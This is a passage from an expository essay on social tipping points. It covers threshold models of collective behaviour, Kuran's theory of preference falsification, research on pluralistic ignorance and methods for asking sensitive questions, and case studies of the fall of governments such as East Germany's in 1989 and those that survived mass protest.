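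Salganik and colleagues concluded that experts fail to pick hits because there is a limit to what anyone could predict, however skilled or well informed. This is the third explanation of a missed cascade. The conclusion is fair for the middling songs, where a few early downloads could decide the outcome, but it applies less to the very best and worst songs, whose quality gave some indication of how they would do.

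The Music Lab result is compatible with the 96 per cent because the two studies tested different things. Andreoni and colleagues tested whether a group would leave one norm for another when the rewards strongly favoured one answer, while Salganik and colleagues tested which of many similar options would win. A forecaster in the Music Lab could safely have predicted that a few songs would take a large share of the downloads, but would have had little idea which ones. Someone who expects unrest across a dozen similar countries may likewise have good reason to think that some government will fall but no way of telling which.

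### Early warning signs

Even if nobody can measure thresholds directly, small fluctuations in a population might be a sign that it is close to tipping. The idea comes from the study of ecosystems and the climate, and it applies here because the closer the slope of F, the threshold distribution, is to 1 at a stable level, the longer a disturbance takes to fade. Suppose a rumour draws extra people to a protest that had settled at a stable size. After one round, a fifth of the extra crowd is left if the slope is 0.2, but nine-tenths if it is 0.9. At the point where the stable level disappears, the slope is 1 and the protest no longer shrinks back.

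When recovery is slow, new disturbances arrive before old ones have faded, so participation swings more widely and its variance rises. Each round also resembles the one before it more closely, so the correlation between successive rounds rises. For small, random disturbances of constant size, this correlation equals the slope, s, and the variance of participation is 1/(1 − s²) times that of the disturbances.

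The table applies this to the bell curve with an average threshold of 25, where the low stable level vanishes at a standard deviation of about 12.22.

| Standard deviation of thresholds | Stable level (%) | Slope, and correlation between rounds | Variance, relative to the disturbances | Share of a disturbance left after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 11 | 1.7 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 1% |
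| 12 | 4.0 | 0.72 | 2.1 | 19% |
| 12.2 | 5.5 | 0.91 | 5.8 | 62% |

In principle, these signs are what a forecaster needs, because they appear while participation is still low and do not require anyone to reveal a threshold. But much of the warning comes very late and is hard to interpret. From 50 rounds of data, an estimate of a true correlation of 0.72 could easily fall anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, so it would not reliably distinguish the last two rows. Fifty rounds might take an hour in a crowd but would take four years with a monthly poll.

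The signs can also be absent before a real cascade. If a few people happen to act before their thresholds are reached and set off everyone else, neither F nor the speed of recovery changes beforehand. A sudden event such as the killings in Nepal can shift many thresholds in a day, leaving no gradual approach to detect. False alarms can occur because thresholds drift very close to the tipping point and stay there for years, or because variance rises only in response to larger disturbances.

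Financial markets are one of the few places where researchers have been able to check for early warning signs, because their records are long and frequent. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues (2016) examined major crashes in three American and two European stock indices. Variance rose before the crashes, but they found no sign that the markets were recovering more slowly from shocks. They concluded that growing shocks had caused the crashes and that the markets had probably not been approaching a tipping point. They warned that rising variance could give false alarms.

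There is much less evidence on protests and social norms. Global Tipping Points (2023), a large international report, noted that no specific system existed for tracking early warning signs of the social tipping that damage to the climate and ecosystems might cause. Andreoni and colleagues suggested using their game as a test bed, since it can produce many societies that tip and many that don't. Forecasters need both kinds, because a sign that appeared before every past revolution would be of little use if it appeared just as often in countries that had no revolution.

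### The argument over 25 per cent

James Özden, who writes about social movements, found the 25 per cent figure in newspaper columns, magazines and climate activism. He also found headlines from the lead researcher and his university that presented it as the tipping point for large-scale social change. In *Social tipping points are probably overrated* (Özden, 2024), he objects that people care far more about eating meat or owning a car than about what to call a stranger's face. He adds that participants earned money for agreeing, whereas people who buy electric cars often pay extra, and that people rarely learn norms through a series of anonymous one-to-one meetings. He cites research on reusable cups that put the tipping point between 50 and 65 per cent.

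Özden is right about the headlines, but Centola and colleagues had written that they did not expect 25 per cent to be universal. The objection about money is weaker than it looks, because the payments rewarded agreement on any name. Until the new name caught on, participants were more likely to be paid for using the old one, which made the confederates' task harder. The objection about attachment is stronger. Simulations by Centola and colleagues suggest that a bias towards the old convention raises the tipping point only slightly, but no participant in the experiment had a deep attachment to "Mary".

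Other estimates support the sceptics. In *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, Andrighetto and Vriens (2022) found that theoretical predictions of the minority needed for tipping range from 3 to 40 per cent, and they doubted that small experimental groups behave as large societies do. The tipping point also varied among the American cities that Card and colleagues studied. A reader who replied to Özden defended a more modest claim that does not depend on a fixed percentage: sudden shifts do happen when people learn what others really think or when a legislature passes a law.

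Critics also complain that researchers use the term "tipping point" too freely. The social scientist Manjana Milkoreit warned of this in a 2022 review, *Social tipping points everywhere?*, and Özden cites a count in which 47 per cent of papers that mention social tipping points came out in 2020 and 2021. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, argue that a label covering ocean currents, social cohesion and food waste explains little about any of them. They also argue that the word "point" suggests a precision that researchers don't have, and that many changes that look abrupt have causes going back decades.

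According to Mother Jones' *Why Describing Climate Shifts as “Tipping Points” May Backfire*, Tim Lenton, a climate scientist who helped popularise the term, replied that the critics' paper misrepresented his and his colleagues' efforts to define it. In *Why some tipping points may be positive for the planet* (Lenton, 2025), he points to the rapid uptake of electric vehicles and solar power as evidence that societies can tip. Rapid uptake alone doesn't prove this, since falling prices could cause it even if buyers ignored one another. But the experiments show that tipping points exist in some groups, and that moving one from 43 to 30 per cent can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success. The critics' case is strongest against people who apply the number or the label to a society where nobody has measured anything.

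### Forecasting without the thresholds

That shift from 43 to 30 per cent also shows why forecasters need to know the thresholds. Estimating that the tipping point lay between 23 and 43 per cent would be impressive for a real norm, but a forecaster who knew only that could not have predicted whether the baseline society would change at all. A poll showing that everyone preferred green would not have settled the question either, because everyone in the failed societies also preferred green.

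A forecaster who doesn't know people's thresholds can still say which developments would make change more likely. In the experiments, these were a smaller penalty for deviating, a larger benefit from change, and public evidence that others wanted it. If a government stops punishing dissent, or a published survey reveals widespread discontent, the forecaster therefore has reason to raise the estimated odds of a cascade, but not to predict when it will happen. The survey's reliability depends on how accurately people report their preferences. The researchers in these experiments didn't face this problem because they assigned the preferences themselves.

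## Why public behaviour hides how close a society is to change

People who fear the consequences of stating their preferences may lie to pollsters. Timur Kuran's theory of revolution centres on preference falsification, which means publicly stating a preference that differs from one's private one because of social pressure or fear. If enough people do this, a government that most people dislike can look secure to its police, to foreign diplomats and to the people themselves.

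### From a private opinion to a threshold

Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) distinguishes a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from their public preference, the side they openly take. Private preferences lie on a scale from 0, full agreement with the government, to 1, full agreement with the opposition. Hardly anyone's public choice decides who governs, so people in Kuran's model choose a side by its consequences for themselves. Supporters of each side reward one another with company and favours, and the rewards grow with the size of the side. But pretending is unpleasant, and more so the further a person's public preference is from their private one.

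A threshold follows from this trade-off. Kuran leaves the exact functions open, but straight lines make the arithmetic easy. Let x be the private preference. Let the reward for backing a side rise from 0 to 1 as its share of public support rises from nobody to everybody. Let h be the value of being completely honest, and g the penalty for openly opposing the government. A person does better by joining the opposition once they expect its share of support to exceed:

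threshold = ½ + g/2 − h(x − ½)

If h and g are both 0.5, someone who completely rejects the government (x = 1) has a threshold of 50 per cent. If the government stops punishing its critics, g falls to zero and the same person's threshold falls to 25 per cent, although their opinion hasn't changed. Kuran therefore thinks, as Tocqueville did, that a hated government is in particular danger when it becomes less repressive.

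Once the penalty is gone, even someone who fully agrees with the government (x = 0) will join the opposition if it reaches 75 per cent. Kuran uses this to explain why revolutionary governments so often persecute people who marched for them. Some marchers preferred the old regime, and the new rulers cannot tell which.

People act on the support they expect, so a rumour that soldiers have changed sides can start a cascade before any soldier has done so. A lower penalty for speaking out can also start one. The angriest people speak first, which makes speaking safer for the slightly less angry, and so on. Growing private anger is a less reliable trigger. In Kuran's 1989 model, it can prepare a revolution but not start one, because if even the angriest person stays silent when alone, making more people angry doesn't change public behaviour. Kuran cites a study by Snyder and Tilly that found no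 correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960.

### Two countries of ten people

Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991) and illustrated it with a population of ten. One version of the example compares two countries, and the table gives each person's threshold as a percentage of the population.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
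|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Country B | 0 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

In both countries person 1 opposes the government openly and the other nine support it. Opposition stands at 10 per cent, and nobody else will join until it reaches 20.

Now suppose an official humiliates person 2 in each country, lowering that person's threshold from 20 to 10. Person 2 joins person 1, which raises opposition to 20 per cent. In country A, that is enough for person 3 to join, which is enough for person 4, and the chain continues until nine of the ten people oppose the government. In country B, person 3 needs 30 per cent, so no one else joins and the government survives.

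The arithmetic is Granovetter's. Kuran added that nobody can see the thresholds in advance, because the people whose thresholds matter have all been behaving like loyal citizens. Even a poll that everyone answered honestly might not reveal the difference between the two countries. Person 3 could dislike the government equally in both but have more to lose in country B, because a brother works in the civil service there.

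Kuran also proposed a measure of the hidden potential for change, which he called revolutionary potential. For a country with one stable alternative to its present state, it equals the rise in public opposition that a revolution would bring minus the rise in expected opposition needed to start it. If a rise of 20 percentage points in expected opposition would lead to unanimous opposition, the potential is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If it takes a rise of 50 points, and opposition would then stop at 80 per cent, the potential is only 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Four of Kuran's imaginary countries have no public opposition, but their potentials are 0, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.85.

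### Dates and odds

In 1991 Kuran predicted that revolutions "will inevitably continue to catch the world by surprise", and he repeated the claim in the title of *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995). Hidden thresholds are a good reason not to predict the month in which a government will fall.

But they don't rule out forecasting probabilities. Suppose that 50 repressive governments each have an independent 2 per cent chance of falling in a given year. The chance that at least one falls is about 64 per cent. Its fall will surprise people who had rightly considered it unlikely, but a forecaster who gave each government a 2 per cent chance of falling would have made no mistake. So Kuran's prediction can be true even if forecasters are perfectly calibrated, meaning that events they give a 2 per cent chance happen about 2 per cent of the time.

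Kuran seems to have accepted something like this. His 1989 article ends with the hope that new survey methods might soon track a society's revolutionary potential and so improve prediction. *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, published by Project Syndicate after the Arab uprisings, argues that unforeseen uprisings are possible wherever repression stops people from speaking openly, so forecasters already know where to look. *The Logic of Revolutions*, a later survey of the research, calls revolutions "typically unforeseeable" but also examines how the likelihood of protest depends on individual freedoms.

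"Inevitably" is also too strong, because private opinion is not always hidden from everyone. Kuran's notes mention opinion polls in communist Czechoslovakia, whose official bulletin carried an instruction to researchers not to show it even to their friends. A forecaster with that bulletin might have estimated the odds more accurately than one without it.

Better information would still leave two difficulties. As Kuran points out, announcing that a country is close to revolution may start one, or may prompt the government to prevent it. The same preferences can also lead to more than one outcome. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, models a small vanguard that uses violence to persuade the public that anti-government feeling is widespread. The model has one equilibrium in which a revolution may happen and another in which it certainly won't. To predict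 the outcome, someone who knew every citizen's private opinion would also have to know which equilibrium the citizens expected.

### How wrong people are about one another

Kuran's theory requires people to misjudge one another's views, and researchers can check whether they do. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people hold a view but wrongly believe that few others do.

A clear example comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands have typically had the final say on whether their wives work. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to sessions in Riyadh. The men said anonymously whether they thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in the room had said yes, with a prize for accuracy. About 87 per cent had said yes, and most of the men guessed too low.

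*Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 8,000 adults in the United States. It found that 79 per cent thought Americans should try to fight global warming, but respondents guessed on average that only 61 per cent did. About 76 per cent of respondents guessed too low. This large error fits the definition of pluralistic ignorance only loosely, because the average guess was still a clear majority.

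The same team's survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries is a better example. Worldwide, 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, but respondents guessed on average that only 43 per cent of their fellow citizens would, mistaking a majority for a minority.

People make similar errors on topics other than women's work and the climate. Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers covering 434 beliefs about other people. They counted a guess as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. Even by this generous standard, more than half of respondents were correct for only a fifth of the beliefs. People made smaller errors about their own group than about outsiders, and those who held a view tended to think it more common than others did.

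Published studies may exaggerate the problem, since researchers have more reason to write up a misperception than an accurate guess. Bursztyn and Yang raised this possibility in an earlier version of the review (2021). They also included papers that did not set out to study errors, but that cannot correct for topics nobody chose to investigate.

### Guesses that drift towards the middle

People who have no idea what others think may simply answer "50 per cent", which would make it look as if the public underestimates any large majority. If about six in ten Americans answered 50 for this reason, while everyone else knew the true figure of 79, the average guess would be 61, which is what Andre and colleagues found. Paying for accuracy doesn't solve this, because people who don't know the figure can't give a more accurate answer.

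The worldwide result is harder to dismiss in this way. If respondents were only drifting towards the middle of the scale, their average guess should have been between 50 and 69, but it was 43. They might have had some other default, such as a general belief that people are stingy. That would still be a mistaken belief about others.

The evidence on attitudes to affirmative action for women is more ambiguous. Respondents underestimate support in countries where most people favour it and overestimate support where only a minority does. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, interpret this as a sign that these countries are close to a tipping point, with beliefs about public opinion lagging behind actual opinion. But the same pattern would appear if people's estimates drifted towards the middle, even in countries where opinion had not moved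 for decades. Repeating the survey could separate the two explanations. If opinion stays still, errors caused by a lag should shrink from year to year, while errors caused by drift towards the middle should not.

### Beliefs that lag behind opinion

Gavrilets and colleagues' main result comes from a mathematical model and doesn't depend on those data. In the model, people have a private attitude, act on it or stay silent, and hold a belief about what others think. All three change over time. People revise their beliefs about others partly by projecting their own attitudes and partly by watching what others do. In simulations, a gap opened between real and perceived opinion even when nobody lied or kept quiet, because beliefs about others changed more slowly than attitudes.

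For example, if support for a change rises by two percentage points a year, and people close a tenth of the gap between perceived and actual support each year, the gap grows until a tenth of it equals two points. Perceived support is then 20 points behind actual support. If opinion stops changing at that point, the gap takes between six and seven years to halve.

In the full model, the gap rises to a peak and then closes, while preference falsification declines steadily. Two surveys of the same society could therefore give different results on whether it suffers from pluralistic ignorance just because they were taken at different times. The gap peaks earlier and higher in "loose" cultures, which tolerate deviation, than in "tight" ones, which have strict norms. The model's timescale depends on how often people get a chance to update. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that 500 steps might take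 50 to 100 days for recycling, but 10 to 40 years for views on abortion. They based the links between culture and the model's settings on theory and have not yet calibrated them with cross-cultural data, so the model is better evidence that a lag can arise than of how long it would last in any particular society.

Forecasters need to know whether fear or lag is hiding the majority's views. An ordinary opinion poll will reveal the hidden majority if people are merely out of date about one another, but if they are afraid, they will tell pollsters the same thing they say in public.

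### What people did once they knew

A misperception matters for cascades only if people would behave differently without it. After the guessing stage in Riyadh, the researchers told a random half of the men how many in their session had supported women working. Each man then chose between a small gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others.

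Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men. About 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other men's wives, and 6 per cent had interviewed for one, compared with 1 per cent. The informed men's wives were only slightly more likely to be working outside the home, and the difference could have been due to chance. So the effect lasted for months and extended to the wives' job searches, but employers also had to decide whether to hire them, and telling men what other husbands thought did not change that.

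Andre and colleagues asked people to divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity, and carried out the choices of a randomly selected few. Telling respondents that 79 per cent of Americans thought people should fight global warming raised the average donation by $16, or 6.3 per cent. The effect was larger among people who doubted that climate change was real or dangerous. Respondents donated during the same survey, so the result does not show whether they acted differently a month later.

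The donations also help answer the objection that stated support is weak evidence, since anyone can tell a pollster that they care about the climate. The percentages imply that even people who had received no information gave away about $255 of the $450, and respondents underestimated other people's donations as well as their stated support. But giving away part of a windfall one will probably never receive is still easier than giving up flights or meat.

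Bursztyn and Yang's review found that corrections usually changed beliefs, but large changes in behaviour often appeared only in studies that looked for them immediately afterwards. The Saudi result is therefore better than typical, and forecasters can't assume that publishing a poll will have lasting effects. A brief change in behaviour might still be enough for a cascade if the first people to act bring in others before the effect fades. Studies that inform scattered individuals can't detect this, because the people who change their behaviour mostly can't see one another doing so.

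Correct information about turnout can even discourage people from acting. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked university students in Hong Kong whether they planned to attend an annual pro-democracy march and how many others they expected to go. The researchers then told some students how many of their fellow students planned to attend. Those who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, apparently because they felt they were not needed.

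A threshold model assumes the opposite. The march was legal and took place every year, so numbers offered less protection than they would against a government that shoots protesters, and the result may not hold in such a country. Still, it means that people in a hidden majority won't necessarily act once they learn they are the majority. Andreoni and colleagues' baseline societies got stuck in a similar way, with each member waiting for others to go first.

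### Asking without making people answer

If people hide their opinions out of fear, researchers need to ask in a way that does not expose them. The simplest way is anonymity, which worked with the husbands in Riyadh. It works less well where people suspect that the pollster is an informer, so survey researchers have designed questions whose answers would not reveal an individual's opinion even to the pollster.

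In a list experiment, half the respondents see a list of, say, four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I support the president". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40 per cent of people agree with the sensitive one, although the researcher does not know which people.

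In a randomised response survey, each respondent tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If a share p of the population would truthfully say yes, the share of yes answers is ½ + p/2. When 70 per cent say yes, p is 40 per cent.

Both methods protect respondents' privacy but are less precise than a direct question. With 1,000 respondents, a direct question has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A list experiment of the same size typically has a margin of about 12 points, because the harmless statements add noise. It can distinguish a popular government from a hated one, but it can't reliably detect a change of a few points from one year to the next.

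The methods can also fail because of how people respond. A person who agrees with everything on the list, or with nothing, reveals their answer by giving the highest or lowest number. In a coin survey, frightened people may refuse to say "yes" even when the rules require it. If the true figure is 40 per cent and one in five of those who toss heads says "no", the share of yes answers falls from 70 to 60 per cent and the estimate falls to 20. The survey then misses half of the dissent, and the error is largest where people are most afraid.

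Indirect questions don't always uncover hidden opposition. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, ran list experiments in Russia in early 2015 and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80 per cent, within ten points of the figure from direct questions. Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found a much larger difference. More than 90 per cent of their respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support at 50 to 70 per cent.

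These methods measure private preferences, not thresholds, so neither result predicts what Russians or Chinese people will do. Even a flawless list experiment could produce the same figure for countries A and B.

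## Governments that fell faster than almost anyone expected

East Germany's communist government looked secure until the autumn of 1989, when it lost control of the streets in about a month. Soviet troops had crushed an uprising of half a million people in June 1953, and mass demonstrations were unheard of for the next 36 years (Lohmann 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*).

### Leipzig, autumn 1989

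Before East Germany's government fell, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, ended Moscow's guarantee of military support for its allies, and Hungary began dismantling its border fence with Austria. Hungary opened that border to East Germans on 11 September, and 15,000 of them reached the West within three days, according to *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (Bleiker, 1993).

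Others stayed and protested. St Nicholas' Church in Leipzig held prayers for peace on Mondays, and on 4 September people gathered outside with banners calling for an open country. Secret police agents tore the banners down (Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*). Three weeks later, police blocked the streets to the market, so the crowd marched along the city's ring road. The police seemed surprised and let it pass, according to *September 25, 1989*, an account by the local museum Runde Ecke Leipzig. They broke up the next march violently, but the crowd still roughly tripled each week from 18 September to 9 October, according to figures in Schindelbeck's *„Jeder bringt noch einen mit“*.

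Many people expected a massacre on 9 October. *The Fall of the Wall* (Bahrmann and Links, 1999) recounts that hospitals cleared wards and prepared extra blood, and that people talked of the killings in Beijing four months earlier. About 8,000 members of the security forces were waiting, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989*. When the local police chief saw the size of the crowd, he suggested a retreat, and the forces withdrew.

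The head of state, Erich Honecker, resigned nine days later. The next Monday's crowd protested against his replacement, Egon Krenz, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*. By 6 November people were marching in pouring rain to demand free elections, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *November 6, 1989*. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

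| Monday | Estimated crowd in Leipzig | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 | Deutschlandmuseum |
| 18 September | 3,000 | Schindelbeck |
| 25 September | 5,000 or 8,000 | Runde Ecke Leipzig; Schindelbeck |
| 2 October | 25,000 | Bleiker |
| 9 October | 70,000 | Bleiker |
| 16 October | 120,000 | Bahrmann and Links |
| 23 October | 250,000 | German History in Documents and Images |
| 30 October | 300,000 | Deutschlandmuseum |
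| 6 November | over 300,000, or up to 500,000 | Lohmann; Runde Ecke Leipzig |

On these figures, the crowds took three or four weeks to grow from 10 to 90 per cent of their peak. But the smooth growth in the table is partly invented. Opp (2012), in *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹*, traced the figure of 70,000 to four opposition activists in a church office. Journalists in Berlin wanted a number, one activist said 50,000, another said 90,000, and they settled on the midpoint. On later Mondays their contact in Berlin told them the crowd must be bigger than the week before, so they gave a bigger number.

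Opp and a colleague measured the area the crowd had filled, 41,500 square metres, and judged from photographs that three or four people had stood on each square metre, which gives between 124,500 and 166,000 people. In a survey a year later, 26 per cent of Leipzig respondents said they had been there, which fits the higher figures. Both methods could overestimate the crowd, since a moving crowd is rarely that dense everywhere and people may falsely claim to have attended a great event, although respondents answered in sealed envelopes. If Opp is right, the crowd grew at least fivefold in the decisive week, and nobody knows how much it grew the week after. The usual figures partly reflect a journalist's assumption about how a revolution should grow, so a curve fitted to them would partly reflect it too.

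Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, argues that the marches spread because each one revealed how many others opposed the government. In Lohmann's model, summarised in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), the government falls once enough opposition has come to light. A crowd reveals most when it is larger than people expected. Tens of thousands marching on a night when everyone fears a massacre reveal more about the opposition than the same number at a licensed rally. The turnout on 9 October would have taught people less if everyone had forecast it correctly.

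The Monday demonstrations continued until 1991, 42 of them in five cycles, but they dwindled. Lohmann argues that this was because there was less left for them to reveal. The marchers had also already got most of what they wanted.

### What Germans had expected

Kuran's 1991 article on Eastern Europe cites a survey of East Germans taken four months after the Berlin Wall opened. The Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, asked them whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Five per cent said yes, 18 per cent said yes but not so fast, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise. So even among those who said they had expected the revolution, nearly four in five had not expected it so soon. People tend to remember having expected whatever happened, so the share who foresaw it was probably smaller.

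Scheuch's *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)* reports how many West Germans expected the division of Germany to end in the foreseeable future. In 1989, 23 per cent thought it definitely or probably would, up from 7 per cent in 1983. Most people were therefore too cautious just before reunification, although opinion had begun to move the right way. But in 1953, 43 per cent had expected this, and the division lasted another 37 years.

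The East German authorities had some private evidence of what people thought. The Central Institute for Youth Research had run large anonymous polls, but most citizens did not know the results, as Lohmann notes.

The marchers may have made a different mistake. Opp argues from surveys in 1990 that they had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. Lohmann objects that the respondents already knew they had succeeded, and shows that people can protest without exaggerating their influence. In Lohmann's example, ten people can overthrow a government if at least three act. Each person values success at 1 and faces a burden from acting, known only to them, that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. People act if this burden is lower than the chance that their own action will be decisive.

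If everyone judges that chance correctly, each person acts with a probability of zero, 3.6 per cent or 28 per cent, depending on what they all expect of one another. The corresponding chances that at least three people act are zero, about half a per cent and 57 per cent. An observer who knew exactly how the costs were distributed and what success was worth still could not tell whether a revolt was almost impossible or more likely than not.

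### Tehran, Damascus and Antananarivo

Kuran also counts the Iranian Revolution among those that surprised the world. In August 1978, after months of protest, the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation. The following month, the US Defense Intelligence Agency expected the shah to stay in power for another ten years. He left the country in January 1979, and his last government fell on 11 February, when the army declared itself neutral. Since the protests were already under way, the agencies misjudged how far and how fast the movement would go, not whether one would start.

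Forecasters first overestimated and later underestimated how soon Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would fall. In December 2011, nine months into an uprising, the US State Department official Frederic Hof told Congress that the government was a "dead man walking", but it lasted another 13 years. By 2024 other governments had begun to treat Assad as permanent. The Arab League had readmitted Syria, and Italy had decided to send an ambassador back to Damascus. Rebels attacked on 27 November 2024 and took Aleppo within days, as large numbers of government soldiers abandoned their positions. On 7 December a US official told CNN that Assad would probably have lost power by the following weekend, but he fled that night.

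Madagascar's government fell more slowly than Nepal's but still within three weeks. Protests over water and power cuts began on 25 September 2025. An army unit called CAPSAT, which had helped bring President Andry Rajoelina to power in 2009, joined the protesters on 11 October, and the army took over three days later.

### Cascades that stopped

Young Moroccans began demonstrating for better schools and hospitals two days after the first protests in Madagascar. Their movement also spread quickly from city to city. But the security forces stayed loyal, the government promised more spending, and the demonstrations faded within weeks.

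China's protests in 1989 came much closer to toppling a government. About a million people filled central Beijing in mid-May, and when the government declared martial law, crowds blocked the soldiers sent to enforce it. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into the city, and observers might reasonably have expected the army to split. But his superiors replaced him, brought in units from across the country, and had them shoot their way to Tiananmen Square on the night of 3 June.

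Huge crowds also marched in Tehran in June 2009 after a disputed presidential election. The Revolutionary Guards and their militia beat and arrested protesters until the marches petered out early the next year. In September 2022, Mahsa Amini's death in morality police custody set off protests throughout Iran. Security forces killed about 500 people, according to human rights groups. These crowds were smaller and more scattered than those in 2009, and strikes never cut off the government's oil income as they had in 1978.

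In Belarus, well over 100,000 people marched in Minsk a week after the presidential election of August 2020, and workers walked out of state factories. Many observers thought Alexander Lukashenko, who had ruled since 1994, was about to lose power. Then Vladimir Putin said Russia had a police reserve ready to help, and promised a loan. By the end of the year, the Belarusian police had detained more than 30,000 people, and the weekly marches had shrunk.

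In all these cases the security forces held together. *The Arab Spring* (2012), a mathematical model of revolt, helps to explain why that matters so much. Let r be the share of the population protesting. The protest can grow only once it is large enough for others to notice, and the police can shrink it only while it is small enough for them to handle. When both forces are at work, r changes at the rate:

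c₁(1 − r) − c₂r

Here c₁ measures how readily people join and c₂ how quickly the police remove them. Joining and removal balance at r = c₁/(c₁ + c₂), which is 20 per cent if c₂ is four times c₁. Suppose the police in one country can handle a protest of up to 25 per cent of the population, and the police in another only 15 per cent. The two countries look exactly the same until the protests reach 15 per cent. In the first, the movement then stalls at 20 per cent, while in the second the police lose control and, in the model, everyone eventually joins.

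Governments can stop a cascade by bringing in more forces, as China did, or by making protest harder to see. Iran and Belarus restricted the internet. East Germany couldn't hide protests effectively because many of its citizens watched West German television, whose coverage of Leipzig encouraged more people to join in, according to the broadcaster DW.

### What a list of collapses leaves out

Suppose that 100 governments face serious protests and analysts give each one a 10 per cent chance of falling. If ten fall, the forecasts were right on average, but only someone who looks at all 100 cases can tell. A book about just the ten that fell would make the analysts look blind, since they had thought each of those governments would probably survive, and a book about just the other 90 could make them look alarmist.

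Famous surprises are therefore poor evidence that people generally expect too little change. Writers choose them because the government fell and hardly anyone had expected it to, so these cases are bound to show people expecting too little. A fair count would also include Hof's remark, the West Germans of 1953, and protests that ended after one evening, which seldom leave a record of what anybody expected.

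The list also makes political change seem faster than it is, because slow changes are less memorable. Poland's communists gave up power in 1989, nearly nine years after the independent trade union Solidarity was founded. Even a forecast made halfway through a collapse needs to be compared with similar crises that governments survived. The US official who expected Assad to last another week overestimated how long he had, but the same forecast for Lukashenko in August 2020 would have been wrong because he stayed in power.

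### Crowds or elites

The historian Stephen Kotkin thinks popular accounts of 1989 give the opposition too much credit. *Uncivil Society*, which he wrote with Jan Gross, argues that the communist establishments brought down their own system. They had borrowed from the West to buy consumer goods, could not repay the debts, and then lost Soviet protection. Outside Poland, where Solidarity had grown into a union of 10 million members, the organised opposition was tiny. At the start of 1989 the Czechoslovak security service counted no more than 500 active dissidents, with a core of about 60. In Hungary few people demonstrated, and party officials who had lost interest in the system helped build up the opposition they then negotiated with.

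This view is more compatible with cascades than it may seem. Kotkin and Gross describe the collapses in countries such as East Germany and Romania as "political bank runs", in which people who had been passive for decades suddenly took part. They dispute that an organised civil society led the collapses, but threshold models do not require leaders. The remaining disagreement is about how much the crowds mattered once the establishment had weakened. In *Civil Resistance in the East European and Soviet Revolutions*, Roberts (1991) holds that civil resistance ended communist rule in Europe.

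Comparing cases in which one factor is roughly constant can help separate the two explanations. East Germans rose in large numbers in both 1953 and 1989, but Soviet troops intervened only the first time. This supports Kotkin's explanation, because a big crowd was not enough while the Soviet Union was willing to shoot. Hungary's government gave up power without facing a big crowd, which also supports his explanation.

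Events in Leipzig give more support to the explanation based on crowd size. Between 2 and 9 October, the Soviet patron, the city and the national leadership stayed the same, while the number of marchers at least doubled by any estimate. The police attacked the first march and retreated from the second. Bahrmann and Links report that police in Halle attacked much smaller crowds on the same night that police in Leipzig held back.

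Even this evidence is mixed. In East Berlin, the security forces withdrew that night from a quiet gathering around a church, so it did not take a huge crowd to make them leave. In Leipzig, three local party secretaries had signed a public appeal for calm that afternoon, before the march began, and Schneider's retrospective account, *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig* (1990), describes local leaders choosing restraint. Part of the local elite had therefore started to change its position before it knew how many people would come.

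Most plausibly, Moscow's decision made a collapse possible and the crowds determined when it came. If so, forecasters should watch armies and foreign patrons at least as closely as public opinion. Gorbachev's change of policy was public, and anyone who believed it had good reason to think East Germany's government was more likely to fall than before.

### Forecasts from statistics

Statistical models avoid the problem with lists of collapses because their data include the countries and years in which nothing happened. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone et al., 2010) describes the best known of these models, which the CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force developed using data from 1955 to 2003. The model uses only four variables: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against minorities. It was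 more than 80 per cent accurate at distinguishing, two years ahead, countries that would become unstable from those that would stay stable.

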